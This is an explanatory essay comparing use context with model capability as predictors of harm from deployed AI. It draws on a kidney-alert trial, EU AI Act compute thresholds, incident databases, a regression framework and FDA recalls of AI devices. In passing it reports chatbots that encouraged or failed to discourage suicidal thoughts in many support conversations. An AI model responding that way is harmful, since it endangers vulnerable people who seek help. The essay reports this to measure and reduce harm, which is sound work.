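# Whether use context or model capability better predicts harm from deployed AI

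## The question and the terms it needs

Governments that want to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide what triggers a legal duty. A law can target particular uses, requiring safeguards of anyone who employs software to screen job applicants, say, or to flag sick patients. It can also target the model, the trained program at the core of such software, once the model is capable enough, however people use it. Both options assume something about where harm comes from. Those assumptions can be checked against the device faults that hospitals and manufacturers have reported for years, the recalls that regulators publish, and the news of AI failures that several organisations collect. The question is whether the context in which people use a system or the capability of the model inside it has better predicted harm from deployed AI.

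A program with very little capability can still do serious harm in some settings. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a very simple program in six hospitals of one health system in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The program compared each patient's creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, with earlier readings. If the level had risen by a fixed amount within two days, or to one and a half times the lowest value of the past week, it recorded an acute kidney injury. A random draw then decided whether clinicians who opened that patient's record saw a pop-up warning. Across all 6,030 patients, the warning made no measurable difference: 21.3% of those with it got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, against 20.9% of those without. At the two non-teaching hospitals, though, 15.6% of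 patients died in the group with the warning, against 8.6% in the group without.

Now suppose someone asks a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, to draft an email. The model can also write working software and explain contract law, which the kidney program cannot do. The person reads the draft, changes a line and sends it, and nobody is harmed.

This contrast is weak evidence by itself. The deaths may not reflect anything general about kidney alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no fall in deaths with such alerts, but less worsening of the injury. Many people also use language models for things riskier than email. Still, a weak program can do damage where a strong one does none, and finding out how typical that is requires defining some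 terms.

### Models, systems and the people responsible

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product around one or more models, including the interface, standing instructions, filters and links to other software. Under the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online text of the definitions in the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The kidney alert, a program with two fixed cut-offs, probably falls outside this definition, so it is best treated as the very bottom of the capability scale.

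A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The language model behind the email might also be used in a tool that summarises medical notes and another that handles refunds.

The provider is the organisation that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. When a clinic buys a note-taking tool, the clinic is the deployer, the toolmaker is the provider, and the company that trained the underlying model may be a second provider. Someone who uses the tool to draft private emails at home is not a deployer, because the EU AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. One company can be the provider of both the system and the model. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024),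 a company that sells a product built on its own general-purpose model has generally put the model on the market as well.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Its use context, or setting, consists of the task, the users, the people affected, the institution and the safeguards once the system is running. In the kidney trial, the intended purpose and the protocol were the same at all six hospitals, so a regulator who classified the alert by its purpose would have put them in one class and seen no reason to treat two of them differently. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the larger teaching hospitals may have had systems that protect patients from errors such as wrong drug doses, which a provider's instructions would not have recorded.

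### Capability, reliability and training compute

Capability is what a model can do at its best, as measured by tests. Reliability is how often a system performs its assigned task correctly under real conditions. Some evidence suggests that capability only loosely predicts reliability, though people often expect a capable model to be reliable.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, meaning that they took actions through other software. One set of tasks required web research and file handling, and the other simulated customer service, with refunds and changed bookings. The researchers ran every task five times. They use "reliability" in a broader sense than a success rate, to cover consistency between runs, tolerance of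 small changes in wording or equipment, the accuracy of the agent's own confidence, and the severity of its failures.

Their measure of consistency shows how the two ideas differ. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does an agent that fails every time. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. A weak agent can therefore be perfectly consistent, and a user who knows what it cannot do can plan around it, while a user of a stronger agent that usually succeeds cannot tell which runs will fail.

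Across 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability while accuracy rose quickly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. In the customer-service tasks, though, the most capable models from each company were also the best at following rules, such as checking a customer's identity or charging the correct amount. More capability may therefore go with less harm, and an analyst who assumes harm rises with capability could misread the data. The study covers two simulated test sets, with one software setup for each and a language model judging the violations, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often harm occurs in real use.

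How much unreliability matters depends on the setting. A person who reviews the output before it takes effect, as with the email, catches many of the errors, but nobody catches them if the output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

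Lawmakers who want to regulate capability need a measure they can write into a statute. Test scores are awkward for this purpose because the tests keep changing, so many lawmakers have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A compute threshold is an amount above which a law places extra duties on the model's provider. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A thousand specialised chips, each doing a million billion operations a second at full speed, would need about four months to do that many.

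Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much. By about mid-2025 the group had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the EU's threshold. Developers often don't disclose the true amount, so Epoch infers some of its figures from test scores. When it checked that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

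### Incidents, hazards and exposure

Harm needs a definition too. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the definitions in Perset and Aranda (2024), *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident, so a near miss is a hazard. These definitions are broad enough to include deliberate misuse, psychological injury, reputational damage and copyright infringement. The AI Act's category of "serious incident" is narrower and covers outcomes such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a breach of the EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

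A person can apply these definitions without first deciding whether the model or its surroundings went wrong. The same is true of the definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which depends on an event's effects. This suits a comparison between use context and capability, because the definitions do not bias the count toward either. On hazards, however, Perset and Aranda list the operating context as a possible source of danger, alongside a system's design and training.

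Somebody still has to notice that AI was involved, and the kidney trial shows how hard that can be. Many patients with failing kidneys die without any alert, so no single death at the two non-teaching hospitals would have looked like the result of the software. The researchers found the difference in deaths only because they had a comparison group.

A raw count of incidents also depends on exposure, which is how much people use a system or how many people it affects. If a chatbot is involved in 50 incidents over a billion conversations and a diagnostic tool in five over 10,000 patients, the tool has 10,000 times as many incidents per use. A related term, reach, means how widely a population uses a model, whatever the model can do. Reach complicates the comparison between use context and capability because the most capable models also tend to be the most popular, so a long list of incidents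 involving them may reflect only their popularity.

The trend in AI incidents can look different depending on the denominator. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's records, reports that the number of incidents is rising while the rate per AI-related news event holds steady. News events are a rough substitute for use, since journalists write about what is new and may ignore what has become routine. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the records come from news outlets and probably include only a subset of incidents worldwide.

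### Two kinds of rule

A use-based rule depends on what a system is for. Its duties fall on those who provide or deploy systems for the listed purposes, and it can cover even a simple program if the purpose is sensitive. A capability-based rule depends on what a model can do, usually estimated from training compute. Its duties fall on the company that trained the model, even if every customer uses it for email. The EU uses both kinds of rule. Tristan Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), describes a law that regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Under *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to be among the most capable.

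If use context is the better predictor, a law that bases inspections on compute will cover a few large developers but miss badly run deployments of tools built with little compute. If capability is the better predictor, a list of sensitive uses will always be out of date, and each deployer will struggle separately with a problem that only the developer can fix.

The first of the two positions in this dispute is that harm arises in deployment. On this view, a system's effect on people depends on the task, who relies on the system and what catches its mistakes, so rules should apply to uses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, defend a version of this position in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*.

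The second position is that rules should apply to the model itself because some dangers are present wherever it is used. A model that can give real help with a cyberattack can do so through any product that leaves the ability intact, and a flaw from training passes to everything built on the model. The AI Act's recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, reflect this position. Recital 110, in the copy that the law firm Mishcon de Reya publishes, concerns the "systemic risks" that general-purpose models could pose.

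Few people hold either view without exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse some requests outright, such as those for child sexual abuse material. A reply to them, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues for some safety measures at the model level and others at the system or deployment level.

### Predicting and causing

A factor predicts harm if knowing about it improves one's guess about whether harm will follow. It causes harm if changing it, with everything else left alone, would change the harm. Prediction is the weaker claim, and it is the one the AI Act makes for its thresholds. Recital 111, again in Mishcon de Reya's copy, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of what a model can do and of the systemic risk that comes with it. Training compute doesn't itself injure people, but it is useful to a regulator if it tracks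 something that does.

Both kinds of claim come up in the kidney trial. The trial randomly assigned which patients' clinicians saw the warning, so the extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals are evidence, though not conclusive, that the warning caused harm. The result comes from a secondary analysis of 765 patients, and adjusting for differences between the groups lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. The trial did not randomize hospital type. Patients seemed to be harmed at non-teaching hospitals and not at teaching hospitals, but Wilson and colleagues singled out this difference after the results were in, and they call it premature to blame the type of hospital. They checked whether extra intravenous fluids, specialist consultations or a large number of other alerts explained the deaths, and found that none did.

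The label may be good enough for an inspector who has time to visit only two of six hospitals. It is much less useful to a hospital director who wants to know what to change, since a non-teaching hospital that started training doctors might have just as many deaths as before.

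## Setting up a fair comparison

How much harm an AI system does in a year depends on how often people use it, how likely each use is to go wrong, and how bad the result is when it does. For one kind of harm in one setting:

expected harm = exposure × chance of harm per use × severity

Suppose people use a tool a million times a year, one use in 100,000 injures somebody, and the average injury leads to four weeks of missed work. The tool then causes about ten injuries and 40 weeks of missed work a year. To get a total, an analyst repeats this for every setting and kind of harm and adds up the results.

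Capability and use context can each affect all three factors. A better model may make fewer mistakes but also attract more users. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical model of how much firms rely on AI, predicts that firms with weak controls and a lot to lose from a security breach may instead cut back as capability rises. So the analyst has to decide early whether to measure harm per use or total harm. Harm per use is the fairer basis for comparing models with settings, though someone deciding where to send inspectors may care more about the total.

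### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. The example compares a weaker and a stronger model in two settings, an office where people draft documents and a clinic where staff act on the model's output. Accidents are unintended harms. Misuse is harm that somebody deliberately uses the model to cause, such as fraud.

| | Accidents per million uses | Misuse per million uses |
|---|---|---|
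| Weaker model, office | 2 | 0.1 |
| Stronger model, office | 1 | 5 |
| Weaker model, clinic | 40 | 0.1 |
| Stronger model, clinic | 20 | 5 |

Moving from the office to the clinic multiplies accidents by 20 with either model but doesn't change misuse. Choosing the stronger model halves accidents in both settings and multiplies misuse by 50. Context therefore predicts accidents much better than capability does, but only capability predicts misuse.

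Adding the two columns together hides this. The stronger model raises total harms in the office from 2.1 to 6 per million uses and lowers them in the clinic from 40.1 to 25. Someone with only the totals would conclude that capability is dangerous in offices and protective in clinics, although its effect on each kind of harm is the same in both. Weighting by severity can change the result again. If one act of misuse does ten times the damage of an accident, the stronger model does more weighted harm in both settings, with 51 against 3 in the office and 70 against 41 in the clinic. It is therefore safer to analyse each kind of harm separately and apply severity afterwards.

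### The regression

Real records contain counts, and the rates have to be worked out. The usual tool is a count regression, with one row of data for each combination of model, setting and period:

log(expected harms) = log(uses) + a + b × capability + c × setting + d × (capability × setting)

The term log(uses) is called the offset. It has no coefficient to estimate, so expected harms double when uses double, if nothing else changes. Moving the offset to the left-hand side turns the equation into one for harms per use. *Do US Ambient Air Lead Levels Have a Significant Impact*, a study of lead in children's blood, used the same method for county records, with the number of children tested in place of uses, because a county that tests more children will find more cases.

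Undoing the logarithm turns each coefficient into a multiplier. Let capability be 0 for the weaker model and 1 for the stronger, and let setting be 0 for the office and 1 for the clinic. With uses in millions, the accident figures give a = log 2, b = log 0.5 (about −0.69) and c = log 20 (about 3.0). The interaction term d is zero because the stronger model halves accidents in both places. If it halved them in the office but cut them by three quarters in the clinic, d would be log 0.5, and the effect of capability would depend on the setting. The kidney alert trial suggested a similar interaction, since the same warning seemed to do harm only at the non-teaching hospitals.

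Poisson regression, the simplest model for counts, assumes that their variance equals their mean, but AI incident counts vary much more than that. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found variances 12 to 14 times the mean for self-driving car incidents and deepfakes. They used negative binomial regression, which has an extra parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. Without that parameter, a chance cluster of reports can look like a reliable difference between settings.

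To compare capability with context, the analyst fits the regression on some of the cases and predicts the harms in the rest. Then the analyst refits it without one factor and measures how much worse the predictions get:

importance of capability = average error without the capability terms − average error with all terms

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) described this method for removing one variable at a time and called it leave-one-covariate-out. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, describe software that can also remove a group of variables at once, which is necessary here because context takes up many terms. Dropping capability removes b and d, and dropping context removes c and d.

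Suppose each row of the table in the invented example has a million uses. Without the capability terms, the regression predicts 30 accidents in the clinic for either model, when the true figures are 40 and 20. Without the setting terms, it makes much larger errors, predicting 21 for the weaker model in either place when the true figures are 2 in the office and 40 in the clinic. For misuse, capability matters more. Dropping the setting terms adds no error, but dropping the capability terms gives a prediction of 2.55 for both models, when the true figures are 0.1 and 5.

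Burk and colleagues warn that importance in this sense is predictive and does not imply a causal effect. It also depends on how strongly the two factors are correlated. If every clinic bought the weaker model and every office the stronger one, each factor would carry the same information, and removing them one at a time would make both look useless. The data must therefore include some clinics with the stronger model or some offices with the weaker one.

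The choice of cases to hold out also matters. Holding out random cases tests whether the regression can predict harm in new cases from the models it was fitted on. To find out whether capability scores will help predict harm from future models, an analyst should hold out every case from some models.

### Why a long list of settings has an advantage

A single capability score adds one coefficient to a regression. Twenty use settings add 19, and their interactions with capability add 19 more. On the cases used for fitting, an extra coefficient never makes the best fit worse and nearly always improves it slightly by matching noise. An analyst who compares fit on those cases will therefore tend to find that context predicts harm better than capability, even if the settings are meaningless labels.

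Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed how strong a related effect can be in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 120 cases, each with one continuous predictor and four categorical predictors with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the predictors was related to the outcome. They then ran a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on each dataset. The standard software chose the predictors with more categories more often. Another measure, which shuffles a predictor's values and records how much accuracy drops, averaged about zero, as it should. But its results varied most for the predictor with 20 categories, so that predictor could look important or worthless by chance in any single dataset. A count regression works differently, but it also gives a long list of categories more chances to match noise.

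Scoring the predictions on held-out cases removes most of this advantage, because the noise in new cases is different. But it can also make context look worse than it is, because a setting with only two cases gets an unreliable estimate and predicts badly. One remedy is to group settings by a few features chosen before looking at the harms, such as whether a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. Another is to shuffle the setting labels among the cases, refit the regression, and measure how much importance the shuffled labels get. A single overall capability score may also be too crude if the harm depends on a specific skill, so it may be worth using several test scores.

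### Counts without a denominator

Now suppose the weaker model is used 100 million times in offices and 1 million times in clinics, and causes 200 accidents in offices and 40 in clinics. Clinics are 20 times as dangerous per use, but offices account for 83% of the accidents. Anyone who reads those counts as rates will think offices are five times as dangerous as clinics.

Trends in harm also need to be measured per use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the rise in recorded AI incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 as an acceleration of documented harm, but it doesn't divide by use. If use grew more than 2.4-fold over those two years, incidents per use fell. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, compared an index of usage with an index of incidents and found that usage rose substantially faster. Its incident index mixes near misses with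 actual harms and covers only three years, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. From 2024 to 2025, these harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the total rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, which is a big assumption. After allowing for uncertainty, the researchers put a weight of about 59% on the conclusion that harm per conversation was falling while exposure grew.

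Choosing a different denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose each office worker in the example uses the model 1,000 times a year, while each patient is exposed to a single use. An office worker then faces a yearly risk of 2,000 in a million and a patient a risk of 40 in a million, so the office is 50 times as risky per person, although the clinic is 20 times as risky per use. The per-person figure matters more to an insurer covering office staff, and the per-use figure matters more to a hospital deciding whether to use the tool.

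Often nobody outside the company has the usage data needed to calculate a rate of harm. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US regulators collect crash reports, but those reports alone don't show how much each company drives. Waymo had its own mileage, so it could compare its crash rates over 7.14 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Lin and colleagues don't think relying on the operator's data makes such work invalid, but they want operators to disclose their definitions and comparison groups, and independent researchers to repeat the analysis where possible.

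Misuse is even harder to measure, because attackers don't report what they do and their failed attempts rarely reach a database. For similar reasons, Mengesha and colleagues could not reach a classification for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with each bookmark losing half its weight every two years. This measures how available the tools are, not how many frauds are attempted. Even "misuse per million uses" in the invented example is unreliable, since it depends on how many users are criminals.

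This makes the evidence uneven. Accidents often have a natural denominator, such as miles driven or patients treated, and context is likely to matter most for them. The harms most likely to rise with capability have the least reliable denominators. Weak evidence for an effect of capability may therefore partly reflect how hard that effect is to measure.

### Shares of harm and chances of harm

In the example, 83% of accidents happened in offices, but that figure doesn't give the chance of an accident in an office, which is two in a million. A person choosing where to deploy the model needs to know the chance of an accident in each setting.

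An analyst can still use the share of harms if the share of uses is also available. Offices had 99% of the uses and 83% of the accidents, while clinics had 1% of the uses and 17% of the accidents. Dividing each setting's share of accidents by its share of uses gives 0.84 for offices and 16.8 for clinics, which is the correct 20-fold difference in accidents per use. So a rough survey of where people use a model may be enough to compare settings, even if the total number of uses is secret.

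Collections of incidents don't usually have that second share. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents that harmed children or credibly put them at risk, and assigned each a primary failure, anywhere from design to use. These classifications can help a safety team decide what to investigate. But every case involved harm or a risk of it, so the share with a given failure can't show how often that failure leads to harm. The study also avoids causal claims because its reports are observational and vary in detail.

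### Samples of similar models

All 240 accidents in the example involve the weaker model. Capability does not vary, so the regression cannot estimate its effect, and the setting accounts for every difference. An analyst could truthfully write that capability did not predict harm in this sample, but a reader could wrongly conclude that capability doesn't matter.

Statisticians call this range restriction, meaning that a variable varies less in the sample than in the population of interest. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* notes that the more severe the restriction, the more a study underestimates how well the variable predicts. Kulikowski and Ganzach (2024), in *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research*, describe a close parallel in research that compares intelligence with personality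 as predictors of career success. These studies sometimes use college students, who often differ less in intelligence than in personality, so intelligence looks less important than it is in the whole population.

Partly restricting the range of capability also distorts the comparison. Suppose the weaker model is at 0 on a capability scale, the stronger one is at 1, and the effects increase evenly between them on the log scale. In a sample of models between 0.45 and 0.55, accidents then differ by only about 7% from one end to the other and misuse by about 48%, compared with twofold and 50-fold over the full scale. The effect of the setting is still 20-fold, so it would look much larger than either capability effect.

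Psychologists have formulas that correct for range restriction, but these require knowing the spread of the variable in the full population. For AI, that population may include models that nobody has built yet, so a correction would have to assume that the pattern among existing models continues. Data with a wide range of capability would be better. Use context can also have a restricted range, so a study of several chatbots that people all use at home for the same task cannot show how the setting affects harm.

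### When the model made an error

Many incident reports contain phrases like "the model made an error". Even if the fault was in the model and not in the clinic or office, such a report is not necessarily evidence for regulating the most capable models, since the model may have failed because it was not capable enough.

If the office and the clinic switch to the stronger model and keep the same number of uses, accidents fall from 240 to 120, while misuse rises from about 10 events to 505. Total harms rise from about 250 to 625, yet reports of model errors halve. The added misuse would not appear in those reports because the model did what the user asked, and did it well.

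It is more useful to ask whether a more capable model would have made the harm more likely or less likely in the same setting. A better model would probably have helped if the harm came from a misread scan, but would probably have made things worse if it came from a convincing scam.

Sometimes a model's capability has little to do with how often it responds badly. According to OpenAI figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm until July 2025. The share fell to about 20% after GPT-5 replaced that model in August, and to about 8% after OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October. The second drop came between two versions of the same model, so it probably reflects better safety training more than greater capability. Flaws in safety training are a reason to put duties on the model's provider, but they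 don't show that those duties should depend on how capable the model is.

### What gets reported

The count in a database leaves out the harms that nobody recorded:

recorded harms = exposure × chance of harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Mengesha and colleagues list the steps behind that last factor. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it on, and then the database has to pick it up and accept it as within scope. If a harm has a 90% chance of passing each of these six steps, 53% of harms end up in the database. With a 70% chance at each step, 12% do.

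Differences in recording can badly distort a comparison. In the example, suppose half the clinic accidents get recorded, because hospitals and device makers have reporting duties, but only one office accident in 100 does. The database then holds 20 clinic accidents and two office accidents, and dividing by uses gives a 1,000-fold difference instead of the true 20-fold difference. This error makes context look more predictive than it is. Press attention can do the same for capability, since journalists are more likely to write about a famous chatbot than about an obscure scheduling program.

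Abraham and colleagues compared a news-based source, the AI Incident Database, with a mandatory one. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, while the database depends largely on people who send in news articles. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, and the state recorded up to 22. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months did not produce a significant match. This is one industry with small monthly numbers, but it suggests that news-based counts are a poor guide to short-term changes. Reporting can work much better. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that US aviation systems capture 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, with reports arriving through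 at least ten systems besides the main one.

Some comparisons are still valid when most harms go unreported. If a database misses nine harms in ten in every setting, the ratio between settings is still right, and so is a trend over time if the missing share stays constant. So the analyst needs to know whether reporting differs between the groups, which is easier to find out than the true reporting rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, acknowledges limits in its data. One independent research site supplies its largest block of records, companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible, and reports seldom mention safeguards that worked. It therefore does not use its counts to estimate how common failures are or how risky each vendor is.

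The design of incident reporting forms also affects the comparison. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared several templates. The European Commission's focuses on identifying the product, down to its serial number and software version, while the OECD's puts more weight on how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems interacted. If records describe use context in more detail than model capability, or the reverse, the better-documented factor will tend to look like the better predictor.

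Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If a fault in one model causes trouble in 1,000 workplaces, counting it once makes a model-wide problem look tiny, while counting it 1,000 times without noting the shared model makes it look like 1,000 separate workplace problems.

### A checklist for any dataset

1. Write down the question before opening the data. Mengesha and colleagues use the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the harm itself and the time period.
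2. Find the denominator and who supplied it. Without one, look for the share of uses in each setting. If that is missing too, don't report rates.
3. Separate accidents from misuse, and check whether deaths and minor complaints count equally.
4. Check how widely capability varies, and how widely the settings vary. If either hardly varies, the data can't show its effect.
5. Look for cases where capability and setting come apart, such as the same model in two settings or two models in the same one.
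6. Get the capability measure from tests of the model. Don't infer it from the model's fame or from the incident itself.
7. Find out what one row represents, and mark the rows that share a model.
8. Trace how a case gets into the data, and ask whether a harm in one group is more likely to get in than a harm in another.
9. Count the coefficients on each side, and judge both on held-out cases.
10. For every "model error", ask whether a more capable model would have made the harm more or less likely.

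## Reading medical device recalls and adverse event reports

Medicine has some of the longest records of AI failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised the first two AI-based ones in 1995, for cervical cancer screening. It publishes recalls and reports of faults and injuries, and the law requires manufacturers to submit those reports. Before using these records to compare use context and capability as predictors of harm, an analyst needs to know how a device gets into them.

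### How the FDA sorts devices

The FDA classifies devices by risk and by intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says a device is for. Class I covers the lowest-risk products, such as tongue depressors. Class III covers those that keep patients alive or could seriously injure them, such as implanted pacemakers. Nearly all AI devices are in class II, between the two. The class doesn't depend on how capable the underlying model is in general, so this is a fairly pure use-based rule.

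Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer notifies the FDA before selling the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. Of the 691 AI devices the FDA had cleared by July 2023, 668 took this route. The predicate doesn't have to contain AI, and about a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices without it.

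Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA to let manufacturers with clearance for a related device skip the 510(k) for new radiology software if they monitored it after sale and trained users. The proposal covered four types of software that detect or diagnose suspected cancers, analyse images or alert doctors to urgent cases. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency argued that software that detects a lesion needs a different evaluation from software that scores a lesion the user has already marked. It also reviewed several years of cleared submissions under one product code and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing or results, even though many of the manufacturers already had a cleared device of this kind. The FDA made its refusal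 final in September, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

This is some evidence for the use-based view, since success at one narrow task apparently didn't carry over to a related one. But the results are from tests done before sale, and they come from an agency defending its own procedure.

According to press coverage quoted by the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), the FDA used to regulate programs as devices if they gave a clinician a single recommendation, but these programs can now enter the market without review if they meet the agency's other conditions. The coverage suggests that this could allow unregulated generative AI for tasks such as summarising a radiologist's findings. Makers of such products would not file device reports or announce device recalls.

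The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices has 1,614 entries, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA last updated the list on September 4, according to its *CDRH New* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the FDA authorised 331 AI-enabled devices in 2025, the most in any year. The FDA compiles the list by searching the public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, and it warns that the result isn't comprehensive. Most studies of AI device safety start from some version of this list, so they miss any device whose summary doesn't mention AI.

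### What a recall is

Under FDA regulations, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency believes violates the law and would take legal action against. A correction can be a software patch or a new label, so a recalled device may stay in the hospital. Firms normally start recalls themselves. The FDA can order one if a firm fails to act on a device that endangers health, but it rarely does.

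A device can be recalled without anyone being hurt. Recalls of AI devices have involved a probe handle that might crack, missing precautions on a label, poor documentation of quality procedures, and software that could bring up another patient's images when a doctor compared scans. The software fault is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the documentation failure hardly is. Counting recalls as harms therefore includes cases where no one was hurt, and it can miss injuries from devices that have no unlawful defect.

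### What predicts a recall

Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The researchers used a survival model to estimate each device's hazard, roughly its chance of recall in the next short period if it has not been recalled yet. A hazard ratio of 2 means that one group faces twice the hazard of another. The model also included an assumption that pulls weak effects towards zero, which is a sensible precaution with only 43 recalls and many possible predictors.

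Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with devices that had published studies, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. For devices with reports of incorrect use, the ratio was 3.33, with an interval of 0.97 to 10.71. Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no effect in either case, and Ren and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that both factors are associated with more recalls. The result for incorrect use is more suggestive because almost all of its interval is above 1, but it rests on only 31 devices.

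A device that 5,000 hospitals use will attract more reports of incorrect use than one that five hospitals use, and its manufacturer will have more chances to discover a fault that requires a recall. Incorrect use could therefore predict recalls even if it caused none of them, and more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this problem. Wide use could also explain the largest ratio that Ren and colleagues highlight, 4.28 (1.01 to 13.10), for devices flagged by a tool that monitors devices after they go on sale.

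Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), found a clearer link between recalls and missing validation than Ren and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had a recall. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Their study compared devices with no reported validation to those with any, including tests on old data, while the main comparison in Ren and colleagues is with published studies. Ren and colleagues' model also shrinks weak effects, which probably explains part of the difference in results too.

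Both results depend on what manufacturers chose to disclose. Of the public summaries for the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 323 didn't state a study design and only six described a randomised trial. A missing study design could mean that the manufacturer didn't test the device on patients' data, or only that the summary left the test out. The difference matters little to an inspector looking for warning signs, but it matters a lot to a regulator considering requiring trials to reduce recalls. A manufacturer that skips clinical testing may also be careless in ways that a trial wouldn't correct.

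In the study by Lee and colleagues, the strongest predictor of a recall was whether a publicly traded company made the device. Such companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. The adjusted odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for their devices (2.4 to 14.6). The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. It seems at least as likely that large companies sell more units and have more staff to find faults and run recalls. The regression doesn't account for the number of units in use, so it can't separate these explanations.

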